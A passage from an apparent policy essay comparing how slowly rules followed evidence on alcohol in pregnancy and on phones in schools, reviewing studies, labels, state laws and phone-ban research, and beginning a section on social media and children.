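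Although the evidence was only eleven case reports and 23 sets of old medical records, it persuaded doctors because the children looked alike. Doll and Hill had needed statistics to link lung cancer with smoking, since non-smokers get the disease too, but a doctor who had read the *Lancet* papers could recognise the syndrome in a single child. Reports soon arrived from other countries, and by 1995 more than 2,300 papers had confirmed the harm in many species (Randall and Riley, 1995, *Pattern of Malformation in Offspring of Chronic Alcoholic Mothers*). Rats exposed to alcohol before birth could behave abnormally without any visible defect, which suggested that alcohol could damage the brain without affecting the face.

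Some doctors suspected that malnutrition, poverty or smoking explained the damage. They had a point about who was most at risk. Armstrong cites a 1987 study of women who had at least three drinks a day in pregnancy. The syndrome appeared in 71 percent of poor women's children and 4.5 percent of better-off women's children. The main difference between the two groups was nutrition.

### The syndrome and the wider spectrum

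In 1996 the US Institute of Medicine divided the damage from alcohol exposure before birth into four diagnoses, which *Description of Copy Number Variations in a Series of Children and Adolescents* describes. Doctors now call the whole range fetal alcohol spectrum disorders.

| Diagnosis | What doctors look for |
|---|---|
| Fetal alcohol syndrome | Poor growth, the typical face, and damage to the brain or behaviour |
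| Partial fetal alcohol syndrome | The typical face and impaired behaviour or thinking; also poor growth or a brain malformation if nobody knows whether the mother drank |
| Alcohol-related neurodevelopmental disorder | Impaired behaviour or thinking without the face, in a child whose mother is known to have drunk |
| Alcohol-related birth defects | Particular malformations, in a child whose mother is known to have drunk |

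The typical face of fetal alcohol syndrome has narrow eye openings, a thin upper lip and a smooth area where most people have a groove between nose and lip. When a child doesn't have these features, a doctor has to rely on the mother's account of her drinking and on problems with learning or attention that many other things can cause.

Estimates of how many children are affected therefore vary widely. In a 2018 study of first-graders in four US communities, the American sociologist Philip May and colleagues found that between 1.1 and 5 percent had a fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, depending on the community. Their weighted estimate, which allows for children they did not examine, ranged from 3.1 to 9.9 percent. *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorders and Inadequacy of Care* reports these figures alongside rates of 7.7 per 1,000 worldwide and 19.8 per 1,000 in Europe. Full fetal alcohol syndrome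 is much rarer, at up to 14.6 per 10,000 people worldwide, according to *The Presence and Consequences of Abortion Aversion in Scientific Research*.

France's public health agency estimates that at least one baby a day is born with a fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, and one a week with full fetal alcohol syndrome, according to NordAN's *France launches national campaign* (2026). France has roughly 650,000 births a year, so one a day is about 0.6 per 1,000, some 35 times lower than the European rate. French women do not drink that much less than other Europeans, so the gap probably comes from the way researchers count. *Estimating the Prevalence of Fetal Alcohol Syndrome* (May and Gossage, 2001) distinguishes passive surveillance, which relies on existing records, from studies in clinics and from active searches, in which researchers go out and examine children. Records miss children whom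 no doctor has diagnosed, and NordAN describes the French figure as probably too low.

### Advice first, labels later

In 1977 the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism cautioned pregnant women against having more than two drinks a day. In 1981 the Surgeon General advised all women who were pregnant or considering pregnancy not to drink, and to watch for alcohol in food and medicines. The mothers studied in Seattle had been chronic alcoholics, and the evidence about light drinking was far weaker. A later Surgeon General repeated the advice in 2005.

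In 1988 Congress passed a law requiring warning labels on alcohol. From 1989, every container sold in the United States carried the Surgeon General's advice that women should not drink during pregnancy "because of the risk of birth defects". This was more direct than the first warning on cigarette packs, which said smoking "may be hazardous". The wording of the alcohol warning has not changed since, as Simar Bajaj pointed out in TIME after Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for a cancer warning in January 2025.

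Britain moved more slowly. The Department of Health used to tell pregnant women who chose to drink to have no more than one or two units once or twice a week, because there was "no evidence of any harm" at that level (quoted in *Alcohol Exposure In Utero and Child Academic Achievement*). A unit is 8 grams of pure alcohol, so the limit was 32 grams a week, a little under two medium glasses of wine. In 2016 the UK's Chief Medical Officers replaced this with advice not to drink at all. In a survey of 832 UK midwives, reported in *Barriers and enablers of implementation of alcohol guidelines with pregnant women*, 58 percent said they knew of the new guidelines. Of those, 91 percent knew that the guidelines recommended abstinence, but 19 percent thought that they also allowed the old one or two units.

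Australia and New Zealand require a pregnancy warning on alcohol labels, but they took more than 20 years to agree on one. Pettigrew, Davies and colleagues (2025) blame industry resistance in *Policy implementation learnings from the introduction of a mandatory alcohol pregnancy warning label*. The rule took effect in August 2020 and gave companies three years to adapt. It covers only products labelled after that period, so older stock can stay on sale without a warning, and inspectors cannot easily tell it from products that break the rule. Pettigrew and colleagues photographed thousands of products in Sydney shops and collected more images online. They found the warning on 63 percent of products in 2023 and 78 percent in 2024, with spirits lower at 66 percent. The rule fixes the warning's size and design but not its position, and companies put it on the front of only about 1 percent of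 the products that carried it. On 42 percent of the multi-packs that carried it, the warning was on the bottom.

The Australian warning reads "Alcohol can cause lifelong harm to your baby". Ireland has tried to avoid the loophole in Australia's rules by requiring its forthcoming health labels on all alcohol on sale after a set date. Sellers will be able to add the labels as stickers.

### Did the labels change drinking?

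Janet Hankin and colleagues ran the best-known test of the American label. They tracked drinking among thousands of pregnant women at a Detroit clinic before and after the label appeared. Some months afterwards, light drinkers cut down slightly, but the women who drank most, whose children were at greatest risk, did not.

Studies of drinkers in general are no more encouraging. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* describes one review that found mandatory warnings changed people's intentions but not their drinking, though it rates that review as highly prone to bias. A Canadian review of research from 1995 to 2004 also found little evidence that labels reduced consumption.

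The share of pregnant Americans who reported drinking in the past month rose from 9.1 percent in 2011–12 to 15.2 percent in 2021–22, then fell slightly to 14.5 percent in 2023–24. These figures come from Emilie Bruzelius of Columbia University and colleagues, who analysed telephone surveys of 33,729 pregnant women, as reported in HealthDay's *alcohol use among pregnant women has increased since 2011* (2026). An analysis of the same survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that 4.9 percent had drunk four or more drinks on one occasion and 2.2 percent had drunk heavily, meaning eight or more drinks in a week.

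These figures are rough. *Alcohol Consumption During Pregnancy Among Women Aged 18–49 Years* (Thomas, Gosdin and colleagues, 2026) explains that fewer than half of the people contacted took part, women may understate their drinking, and some who had only just become pregnant were reporting drinks from before pregnancy. The rise does not prove that the label failed, since even more women might have drunk without it, but the label did not stop the increase despite having been on every bottle for more than twenty years.

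### Is light drinking harmful?

Nobody seriously disputes that heavy drinking in pregnancy is dangerous, but the evidence on a glass or two of wine a week is much thinner. Mamluk, Edwards and colleagues set out to collect all of it in *Low alcohol consumption and pregnancy and childhood outcomes* (2017). They looked for studies that compared abstainers with women who drank up to 32 grams of alcohol a week, the old British limit, and that either followed pregnant women forward in time or avoided the usual biases in some other way, and only 26 qualified.

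The data were too limited for a firm conclusion on most outcomes, including the features of fetal alcohol syndrome. Across seven studies, light drinkers had 1.08 times the odds of having a baby who was small for its stage of pregnancy (95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.14). Doctors usually define "small" as the lightest 10 percent, so these odds would raise the risk from 10 percent to about 10.7 percent, or seven extra small babies in every thousand. Nine studies of premature birth gave an odds ratio of 1.10, but the interval of 0.95 to 1.28 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

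Even the result for small babies may not be due to alcohol. Researchers cannot ethically assign women to drink in pregnancy, so they compare light drinkers with abstainers, who differ from them in other ways. The comparison may hide real harm if light drinkers are richer and healthier, or show harm that alcohol did not cause if more of them smoke. *Preterm birth and small for gestational age in relation to alcohol consumption*, an analysis of two Western European studies, found no raised risk of small or premature babies at low to moderate levels of drinking, though the mothers in one of the studies may have misremembered how much they drank.

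Genetic differences can help with part of this problem. Some women carry a gene variant that changes how their bodies process alcohol, and they tend to drink less. Since parents pass on genes more or less at random, carriers should not be richer or better educated than other women on average. *Alcohol Exposure In Utero and Child Academic Achievement* used such a variant to estimate the effect of a mother's drinking on her child's school results. The estimates were negative at every level of drinking, even one to five units a week, but several were imprecise. A single variant also cannot separate the effect of light drinking from that of heavy drinking.

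Elizabeth Elliott, an Australian paediatrician quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, said her group had found no link between low exposure to alcohol in the womb and children's later development. The group did find subtle differences in the shape of the children's faces on 3D images, but nobody knows whether these matter.

Mamluk and colleagues concluded that official guidance could advise abstinence as a precaution but should explain how little evidence there is. Their argument applies the weak precautionary principle to ordinary medicine, and a calculation like the one in the worked example shows why many people accept it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that light drinking does lasting harm. A woman who abstains gives up her drinks whether or not they would have done harm, so abstaining is worthwhile if the harm would be more than ten times as bad as going without a few drinks for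 nine months. Most expectant parents would probably choose to abstain on those terms, even if the chance of harm were much lower. A no-alcohol rule is also simpler to follow than one that requires measuring units, and nobody has found a level that is definitely safe.

The critics mostly object to how officials word the advice. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at potential harms of light drinking in pregnancy*, the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter called precaution reasonable but said the evidence did not justify warnings about the dangers of drinking any alcohol. He hoped the study would relieve the guilt of women who have an occasional glass of wine. Andrew Shennan, a professor of obstetrics, went further, wanting doctors to give women the facts instead of recommending total abstinence. James Nicholls, of the charity Alcohol Research UK, replied that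 the study had found limited evidence of an effect, which is different from evidence of no effect. He also said the Chief Medical Officers had openly described their advice as precautionary and had said that women who drank a little before they knew they were pregnant should not be unduly concerned.

The British officials have the stronger case because they separated what they knew from what they recommended, which many campaigns fail to do. The slogan of the French campaign that began in November 2026, for example, is that in pregnancy "there's no such thing as a small glass", which implies that science has settled whether small amounts do harm. A woman who believes it may spend months worrying about a drink she has already had.

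### When caution does harm

Armstrong argues that American doctors turned a finding about severe alcoholism into a moral campaign. By 1979 Smith wrote that the implications reached far beyond the alcoholic mother. Specialists blamed alcohol for ever more minor problems, often after studying only a few children and no comparison group. In 1984 optometrists suggested screening schoolchildren for fetal alcohol syndrome by measuring the curve of their corneas. Some writers claimed that the ancients had known of the danger and cited the lame god Vulcan, although no myth blames his lameness on his mother's drinking. In 2000 Armstrong and the psychologist Ernest Abel called the result a "moral panic", in which concern had outgrown the evidence. They thought it had drawn attention away from the poor, heavily drinking women whose children were most at risk.

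"Panic" is too strong a word for concern about the syndrome itself, which is real and, if May's counts are right, part of a common group of disorders. The criticism is much more convincing about the focus on women who drink lightly. It also helps explain why American states later passed laws about drinking in pregnancy. By 2016, 43 states had such policies. Some offered help, such as priority for treatment, while others defined drinking in pregnancy as child abuse or neglect.

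Subbaraman and Roberts (2019), in *Costs associated with policies regarding alcohol use during pregnancy*, used the birth certificates of 155 million American babies born between 1972 and 2015 to test eight kinds of policy. They compared births in the same state before and after each policy took effect, adjusting for national trends, each state's own trend, and differences such as the mother's age, education and race. If a policy worked, fewer babies should have been born premature or underweight. None of the eight was linked to an improvement, and four were linked to worse results.

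| State policy | Change in underweight births (percentage points) | Change in premature births (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs where alcohol is sold | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Drinking defined as child abuse or neglect | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Priority for pregnant women in treatment | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Limits on criminal prosecution | +0.5 | +0.9 |

By these estimates, child abuse laws accounted for 12,372 extra premature births in 2015, at a cost of about $583 million in the babies' first year. Warning signs accounted for 7,375 extra underweight births, costing about $152 million.

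A law meant to protect babies could hurt them by discouraging pregnant women who drink from getting prenatal care. Prenatal care staff are the people most likely to find out that a pregnant woman drinks. If she thinks they may report her to child protection officials, who could take her baby, staying away may seem safest. She then misses routine checks that catch other problems and any help to stop drinking. A warning sign could have a similar effect by convincing her that she has already done irreversible damage. Earlier interviews had found women who avoided care for both reasons. In a previous analysis by Subbaraman, Roberts and others, women in states with warning signs had 18 percent lower odds of getting any prenatal care, and women in states with child abuse laws had 13 percent lower odds. Almost all American women get some prenatal care, so the change in absolute numbers was small.

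Other results fit this explanation poorly. Treatment priority and limits on prosecution should reassure women, yet both were linked to more premature births. Laws requiring staff to report women to child protection, which ought to be the most frightening, had no significant link to either outcome. Subbaraman and Roberts suggest that states may give pregnant women priority because they have too few treatment places, and may limit prosecutions because prosecutions are common there. That is plausible, but the same reasoning might explain the apparent effects of the punitive laws. The effects are also small enough that an unmeasured difference between states could produce them, however many births the data cover. An earlier study linked warning signs to fewer babies of very low birth weight, although it did not account for other policies in force at the same time.

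The evidence that these policies do no good is firmer. Roberts, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Pregnancy-Specific Alcohol Policies With Infant Morbidities and Maltreatment*, studied 1.4 million American mothers and infants and found that most of the policies were not linked to less illness or maltreatment. The few linked to an improvement in one outcome were also linked to a worsening in another.

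The two lines of research remain separate. In June 2026 the CDC's Thomas and colleagues suggested warning signs as one way to reduce drinking in pregnancy, without mentioning the studies that link such signs to worse birth outcomes. They also suggested alcohol sales taxes, which a 2026 study by Subbaraman and others linked to fewer premature and underweight babies. A tax makes drinking more expensive for everyone and doesn't give pregnant women a reason to avoid their doctors.

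### How the case differs from tobacco

Smokers mainly harm themselves, but drinking during pregnancy can harm a child who has no say. This strengthens the case for intervening and also makes overreach easier, because officials can present almost any restriction on a pregnant woman as protection for someone else. In December 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a woman's drug use while pregnant was not child abuse under state law.

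The burden also falls much more on individual women than on drinks companies. Some recent campaigns try to spread it. Australia's Every Moment Matters campaign now urges partners, relatives and friends to skip alcohol too, under the line "We all have a part to play", according to NordAN's *Australia expands Every Moment Matters campaign* (2026). Drinks companies have also paid for awareness work, including the British campaign described in National FASD's *Welcome to Just One Choice* (2026), which Diageo, Heineken UK and two industry bodies support. Such money may do good, but the industry has a history of promoting its own soft slogans, such as "Get the Facts", to head off compulsory warnings, as Pettigrew and colleagues note.

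### Alcohol's five dates

| | United States | Years after 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence | 1973: the Seattle team's *Lancet* papers | 0 |
| Expert agreement | About 1979, on heavy drinking only | 6 |
| First official warning | 1977: caution against more than two drinks a day | 4 |
| First binding rule | 1988: label law, in force from 1989 | 15 |
| First measured fall in harm | None | – |

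The delay is 15 years, the same as for tobacco, or 20 if the count starts with Lemoine. Some state policies are older than the label law, and counting to those would shorten the delay. The date of expert agreement is a judgement based on the medical literature. By 1979, reviewers were describing the evidence for the syndrome as enormous. Experts still disagree about light drinking.

The delays were similar, but the histories differed. American officials warned the public about alcohol in pregnancy within four years, while doctors were still arguing about the cause. Cigarette smokers waited seven years for a warning. Binding rules took much longer elsewhere. Australia's mandatory warning label came 47 years after the *Lancet* papers, and in 2025 the UK was still considering one.

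The last row is empty partly because no reliable series shows whether the disorders have become rarer. Doctors miss most cases, and researchers have counted the rest in different ways at different times. Surveys of drinking, the best substitute, give no reason to think the disorders have declined.

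## Phones in schools

Binding rules about cigarettes and alcohol in pregnancy came years after experts had agreed on the harm. But by 2026 most countries restricted phones in schools, while researchers still disagreed about whether the restrictions help pupils learn.

### How policy reversed

In the mid-2000s, Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration began strictly enforcing an existing ban on phones in New York City's public schools. Pupils at schools with metal detectors often paid a dollar a day to leave their phones in a van outside. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio lifted the ban so that parents could reach their children. The head of the city's schools said this would also reduce inequality, since the schools with metal detectors mostly served poorer pupils. Since September 2025, New York State has required its public schools, including the city's, to stop pupils using smartphones from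 the first bell to the last.

Prinstein and Evans (2026) report in *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* that American schools mostly left phone rules to individual teachers in 2018. By late 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies on pupils' phones, 22 of them passed that year. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, put the number at 40 states or more by November 2026.

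France introduced a national ban in 2018. In July 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, called for schools to use technology only where it supports learning. It counted national bans in 60 education systems (30 percent) at the end of 2023 and 79 (40 percent) a year later, according to the GEM Report's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025). By March 2026 the count was 114 (58 percent), according to Business Today's *Not just distraction* (2026). The share in mid-2023 is uncertain. The Irish Times' *Unesco calls for global ban on smartphones in schools* (2023) reported bans in one country in six, while UNESCO now puts the June 2023 share at 24 percent. The totals include both strict and loose rules, and some bans cover only primary schools. Saudi Arabia withdrew its ban after disability groups objected that some pupils need their phones for medical reasons.

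England took longer to decide. The government planned a ban in 2021, but school leaders condemned it as out of touch, and early in 2022 ministers left the decision to head teachers, according to the University of Birmingham's *A global ban on smartphones in schools*. In 2024 the government advised schools to prohibit phones all day, but heads could ignore the advice. Conservative members of the House of Lords then held up a large education bill to get a legal ban, which the Lords backed in one vote by a majority of 107, as Bro Radio's *Schools in England could be forced to ban mobile phones* reported. Ministers instead offered a power to act on the results of a consultation that asked whether a legal duty was "supported by the evidence", according to a note from the UK Parliament. On 20 April 2026 they announced they would make the existing guidance binding, as Wrigleys' *Mobile phones in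 schools guidance to become statutory* (2026) explains.

The guidance took legal force in June, and five months later the government said it would go further. Schools can currently let pupils keep phones in their bags as long as staff don't see or hear them. From September 2027, schools will have to make phones inaccessible all day, according to Greensheets' *Calls for funding, as government strengthens mobile phone guidance again* (2026). Whittaker (2026) noted in *Ministers to change mobile phones in schools guidance..again* that ministers had not published the wording and would discourage the bag rule without fully banning it.

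The law changed less than the headlines suggested because 99.8 percent of primary schools and 90 percent of secondary schools already limited phones, according to official figures that the English school SWRA (2026) passed on to parents. Yet 58 percent of secondary pupils said classmates used phones without permission in at least some lessons. Pepe Di'Iasio, who leads a head teachers' union, said in SEN Magazine's *Government amendment to children's wellbeing and schools bill to replace existing guidance* that a legal ban "doesn't really change very much" and that money for lockers or locked pouches would help more.

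### What the first studies found

Ideally researchers would choose schools at random to ban phones, but schools rarely agree to that, so most studies use difference-in-differences. They compare the change in results at schools that banned phones with the change over the same years at similar schools that did not. The method works only if results in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the bans. Researchers report the gain in standard deviations, a measure of the spread in pupils' scores. A gain of 0.01 standard deviations would raise the median pupil by about 0.4 of a percentile point.

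Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) studied 91 secondary schools in four English cities this way. After a ban, exam results at age 16 rose by about 0.06 standard deviations. Pupils with the weakest earlier results gained 0.14, while those with the strongest gained nothing. If that is right, bans reduce inequality, which is the opposite of what New York's officials argued.

Dany Kessel, Hulda Hardardottir and Björn Tyrefors repeated the analysis in 2020 with Swedish schools and more complete data. They found no gain for any group and could rule out even small ones. There is also reason to doubt the English result, because those schools mostly introduced their bans before smartphones were common, yet their gains were much larger than those found since. A school that bans phones may also be tightening discipline in other ways.

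Later European results were more favorable to bans. In two Spanish regions that banned phones in 2015, scores on international tests rose and bullying fell. Sara Abrahamsson found that bans in Norwegian middle schools raised girls' grades but not boys', and reduced mental health consultations and bullying.

Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared the wellbeing of 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them. Pupils at the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but no less over the day as a whole, and their wellbeing was no better. The study observed the schools at a single point in time, so it cannot show how pupils would have fared without a ban. Still, it raises the possibility, awkward for supporters of bans, that pupils catch up on their phones after school.

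The only randomised trial took place in colleges, not schools. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, researchers in the Indian state of Odisha studied 17,000 students at ten institutions. They randomly chose fields of study in which students put their phones in cubbyholes before class. Average grades rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and weaker students gained more. Because of the random assignment, this is the most trustworthy evidence of cause, but the students were young adults in classrooms with few laptops.

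David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a large urban district in Florida, where a state law on phones took effect in 2023. The district told pupils to silence their phones and keep them out of sight all day. Because the rule applied to every school at once, Figlio and Özek compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily with schools where they had not. Disciplinary incidents rose in the first year. In the second, attendance improved and test scores rose by 0.6 of a percentile point overall and 0.9 in middle and high schools.

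### Locked pouches in American schools

Two larger studies from 2026 examined a stricter measure, in which pupils seal their phones in a magnetically locked fabric pouch on arrival, keep the pouch with them, and unlock it at the end of the day. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, used sales records from Yondr, the main manufacturer, to find out when schools adopted the pouches, then compared these schools with similar ones that had not.

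Pupils used their phones less. Teachers reported that the share using them in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 percent. Test scores did not change on average, and Allcott and colleagues could rule out an average gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations over three years. Scores rose slightly in high schools, especially in maths, and fell slightly in middle schools. Attendance, classroom attention and online bullying changed little. In the first year, suspensions rose by about 16 percent and pupils' wellbeing fell by 0.2 standard deviations. The rise in disciplinary incidents faded, and by the second year after adoption wellbeing was 0.16 standard deviations above its starting point. Those later figures come only from schools that adopted early, so part of the recovery may reflect differences between early and late adopters.

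Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026), in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, used test scores from 3.3 million pupils in 4,600 schools to measure how much each pupil improved between autumn and spring. In schools with phone pouches, pupils gained an extra 0.0087 standard deviations a year, which Burland and colleagues translate into one or two weeks of extra teaching. Low scorers gained no more than others, though fewer pupils suffered large losses in reading. The estimated effects of statewide bans in 2025–26 were 0.015 standard deviations in reading or 0.019 in maths, depending on the type of ban. But scores in the states that passed bans were already following a different trend, so Burland and colleagues don't treat those figures as proof of causation.

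The table puts the average gains in the same units.

| Study | Gain (standard deviations) | Percentile points for a middle pupil |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2016 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Sweden, 2020 | none | 0 |
| Indian colleges, 2025 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| Florida, 2025 | about 0.015 | 0.6 |
| US pouches, Allcott and colleagues | at most 0.008 | at most 0.3 |
| US pouches, Burland and colleagues | 0.0087 a year | 0.3 a year |

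The last two rows look almost identical but imply different long-term effects. Burland and colleagues think the extra growth continues each year, which would add up to about 0.026 over three years. Even allowing for pupils who join or leave the school, the average over those years should exceed the ceiling of 0.008 that Allcott and colleagues set. If the gains accumulate, bans could undo about half of the slow decline in American scores that began in 2013, but otherwise the gain is too small for any teacher to notice.

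Thomas Kane, one of the Harvard economists behind the larger estimate, told Barshay that pouches are still a bargain because they cost about $25, while tutoring costs thousands of dollars per pupil. Tutoring at $2,500 would have to raise scores by 0.87 standard deviations, an enormous gain, to be as cost-effective as the pouches. But the $25 leaves out the time staff spend on enforcement and the lessons suspended pupils miss. Barshay was unimpressed because the gain from pouches was less than a tenth of the size she had learned in graduate school to call small.

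### Why the results differ

The effect of a phone ban depends heavily on the rule it replaces. Many of the American comparison schools already told pupils to keep phones out of sight, so the pouch studies mostly measured the effect of moving from a mild rule to a strict one. A school where pupils use phones freely might gain more from a ban.

Enforcement varies too. Phone signals from school grounds fell by about 30 percent by the third year in the study by Allcott and colleagues and by about 20 percent in the other pouch study. These figures understate the change in pupils' phone use because they include adults' phones and phones that nobody is using. But even with locked pouches, pupils can use a second phone.

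Pupils can also find other distractions. Figlio told The Hechinger Report that they turn to games, messages and social media on the laptops that schools still allow. This may explain why removing phones worked better in Indian lecture rooms than in Sweden, where schools had relied on computers for decades. Without their phones, younger pupils may also disrupt lessons in other ways. *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (Juhaňák, Černický and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 countries and found less distraction under bans, but in several countries also more disruption and weaker maths results. Schools with unruly classes may be more likely to ban phones, so the comparison does not prove that bans caused these problems.

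A school phone ban covers only about a fifth of a pupil's waking hours in a year, assuming seven hours a day for 180 days. If phones harm learning mainly by cutting into sleep, homework or reading, a ban can do little to prevent that harm. Near-zero gains from bans therefore do not show that phones are harmless.

Findings differ most on which pupils benefit. Weaker pupils gained in England and India, but not in the largest American study. Girls gained in Norway, whereas boys gained more in Florida. When researchers test many groups, some will show a gain by chance, and this pattern looks a lot like chance. The difference between American high schools and middle schools has a more plausible explanation, which is that a ban has more distraction to reduce among older pupils. In a survey that Allcott and colleagues cite, 72 percent of high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem,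 against 33 percent of middle school teachers.

### A reason to act without proof of harm

A ban could be justified even if phones did no measurable damage to learning, because many pupils and parents would like less phone use but do not want to be the only ones to cut back. This is a collective action problem, in which individually sensible choices lead to a result that most people involved dislike.

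Suppose each pupil rates an ordinary school day, with everyone on their phones, at 0. They rate a day when nobody has a phone at 3, because friends talk at lunch, and a day as the only one without a phone at −5. No pupil will give up their phone alone, but a school rule can get everyone to do it together, which would leave them all better off.

How hard the rule is to enforce depends on how pupils rate being the only one with a smuggled phone. If they rate it 1, because nobody else is online to message, most will keep the rule once others do. If they rate it 4, every pupil has a reason to cheat, and teachers will have to police the rule every day. Interviews with 61 young people for the Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026) give some support to both possibilities. Some described more conversation and new friendships, while others described an enforcement "arms race" that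 damaged trust between pupils and staff.

Surveys show more support for banning phones during lessons than for the whole day. In the United States, 64 percent of high school students back a ban during class, but the vast majority oppose a full-day one. Allcott and colleagues found that parents support phone pouches, while pupils tend to oppose them. Pupils at schools with bans view restrictions more favourably than pupils elsewhere. They may have come to like the rule, or schools with willing pupils may have been quicker to adopt it.

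In terms of the earlier worked example, the collective action argument lowers B, the loss from a false alarm. If most pupils prefer a phone-free day, B is zero or less, and a ban is justified even if there is no chance that phones cause harm. Bans also meet Collingridge's test of staying easy to correct, as New York showed when it lifted its ban in 2015.

But the argument is stronger for a rule in each school than for a national law. A head teacher can solve the problem among pupils in one school, and 90 percent of English secondary schools had already tried. A national law adds backing for staff who face resistance from pupils and parents.

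### Cigarettes or cars

Daisy Christodoulou, a British education writer who has opposed phones in classrooms for more than a decade, used to compare them to cigarettes. In No More Marking's *What would Mr Toad make of school phone bans?* (2026), she explains why she now prefers to compare them to cars. Society could do without cigarettes, which have few benefits, but phones have many, and the economy would stop functioning if they all vanished tomorrow. Cars quickly became indispensable and did terrible damage, and people chose to keep them under rules about who may drive and where.

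She learned from cigarettes how quickly opinion can change. In the mid-1990s a ban on smoking in pubs seemed absurd to her, but within about a decade Britain had one. She has seen the same change in schools, where teachers who used to argue with her now tell her how well their phone bans are going. She thinks laws cannot get far ahead of public opinion, and that a national phone ban some years ago would have led to mass evasion. Now that opinion has changed, she wants legislation, because teenagers and parents cannot solve the collective action problem alone.

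The car comparison leads to a different policy from the cigarette one. The British government hopes to phase out smoking, but few people want to phase out driving. Towns close some streets to cars, while motorways stay open. Similarly, Christodoulou would keep pupils largely off screens while letting schools use more technology behind the scenes. Her company, No More Marking, is working on software that reads handwriting, which would let pupils write on paper instead of laptops. She has a commercial interest in that solution, but it does address the substitution problem that Figlio described. She also accepts that early rules can be foolish, and cites the 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle.

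She is right about the benefits of phones, and cars are a better comparison than smoking for phones in general. The comparison with smoking fits better for phones in school. A classroom phone ban resembles a workplace smoking ban because both leave people free to do as they like elsewhere and both protect bystanders, in this case the pupils at the next desk. Neither comparison shows how strong the evidence is, and the research on school phones is far weaker than the case against smoking was in 1957.

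### The case that bans are running ahead of the evidence

David Buckingham, a British scholar of media education, thinks the push to ban phones is moving dangerously fast. In *Media bans and media literacy* (2026), he wrote that the April announcement seemed to ignore much of the available evidence and that Conservative peers had essentially forced it on the government. He thinks the mood resembles earlier media panics, such as the British campaign against horror comics in the 1950s, and that blaming phones lets politicians avoid harder subjects, such as inequality and teacher shortages.

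Buckingham makes his case more fully in an earlier essay, citing two systematic reviews, one British and one Australian, that found little research on bans, with mixed results. He accepts restricting phones but not banning them, and expects rules that pupils help to write to work better than rules that adults impose. He argues that pupils get round bans by handing in one phone and keeping another in a pocket, and that a ban makes it harder to teach children to use phones sensibly. He has seen no evidence that school uniform improves learning either, and suspects that both policies appeal because they look tough.

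Aberdeen City Council (2026) shares some of these doubts. Its review of the research found no consistent evidence that bans reduce bullying, and some pupils in the studies it covered said they missed being able to reach their parents. According to Greensheets, the British government justified its stricter rules for 2027 by citing a fall in international test scores and a poll in which 40 percent of children aged 9 to 16 turned down real-world activities to spend time online. Neither shows that keeping phones out of school bags would help.

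Buckingham has good reason to say that politicians promise more than the research supports, and the pouch studies, which appeared after the reviews he cites, strengthen that point. His comparison with uniforms helps his case less, because schools choose uniforms without clinical trials and few people think they need them. He accepts that inconclusive research is not a reason to do nothing, and that talk of panic can be a way of dismissing genuine worries. He mainly objects to forcing schools to ban phones.

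### Phones' five dates

| | England | Years after 2016 | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence | 2016: Beland and Murphy | 0 | Yes: Sweden found no effect |
| Expert agreement | None | – | – |
| First official warning | 2024: non-binding guidance | 8 | Partly: ministers had planned a ban in 2021, and UNESCO issued its warning in 2023 |
| First binding rule | June 2026: guidance takes legal force | 10 | No |
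| First measured fall in harm | None | – | Yes: the American gains are tiny, and researchers disagree about them |

On these dates the delay is ten years, but that figure is less meaningful than the 15-year delay for tobacco because it starts from a single study that another team failed to reproduce. France acted two years after that study, and New York City's ban is older than the iPhone.

The second row would be blank whether the alarm was false or the harm was real but researchers had not had time to measure it. The last row may show which is true. If the gains that Burland and colleagues found build up, schools that have used pouches for six years should be about 0.05 standard deviations ahead of similar schools, a gap several times larger than the smallest effect either American team could detect.

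## Social media and children

In 2026, people who want early rules for AI cite social media more than any other case. Most parents watched it happen, some of the same companies now offer chatbots, and people are again worried about children. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, hopes that after social media "we're not going to sleepwalk into this next tech revolution", as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*. Meta gave teenagers restricted Instagram accounts in 2024, 12 years after it bought the app, while OpenAI took about four years to do the same for ChatGPT.

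Governments and juries acted on social media while researchers were still arguing about how much it harmed children. Any lesson that assumes governments ignored a clear harm does not fit this case.

### The case for harm

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularised the case that smartphones and social media have harmed childhood. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents*, written for the annual *World Happiness Report*, that social media is unsafe for the teenagers who use it today. They also think its spread helped cause the rise in teenage depression and anxiety in many Western countries in the 2010s, though they concede that this historical claim is harder to prove.

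Some of their evidence is testimony. In a poll they ran with the Harris Poll, 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never been invented, while 17 percent wished the same of Netflix. They also cite direct harms that researchers do not dispute, such as sexual blackmail, which Snapchat users were reporting about 10,000 times a month in 2022. The scientific dispute is mostly about depression and anxiety.

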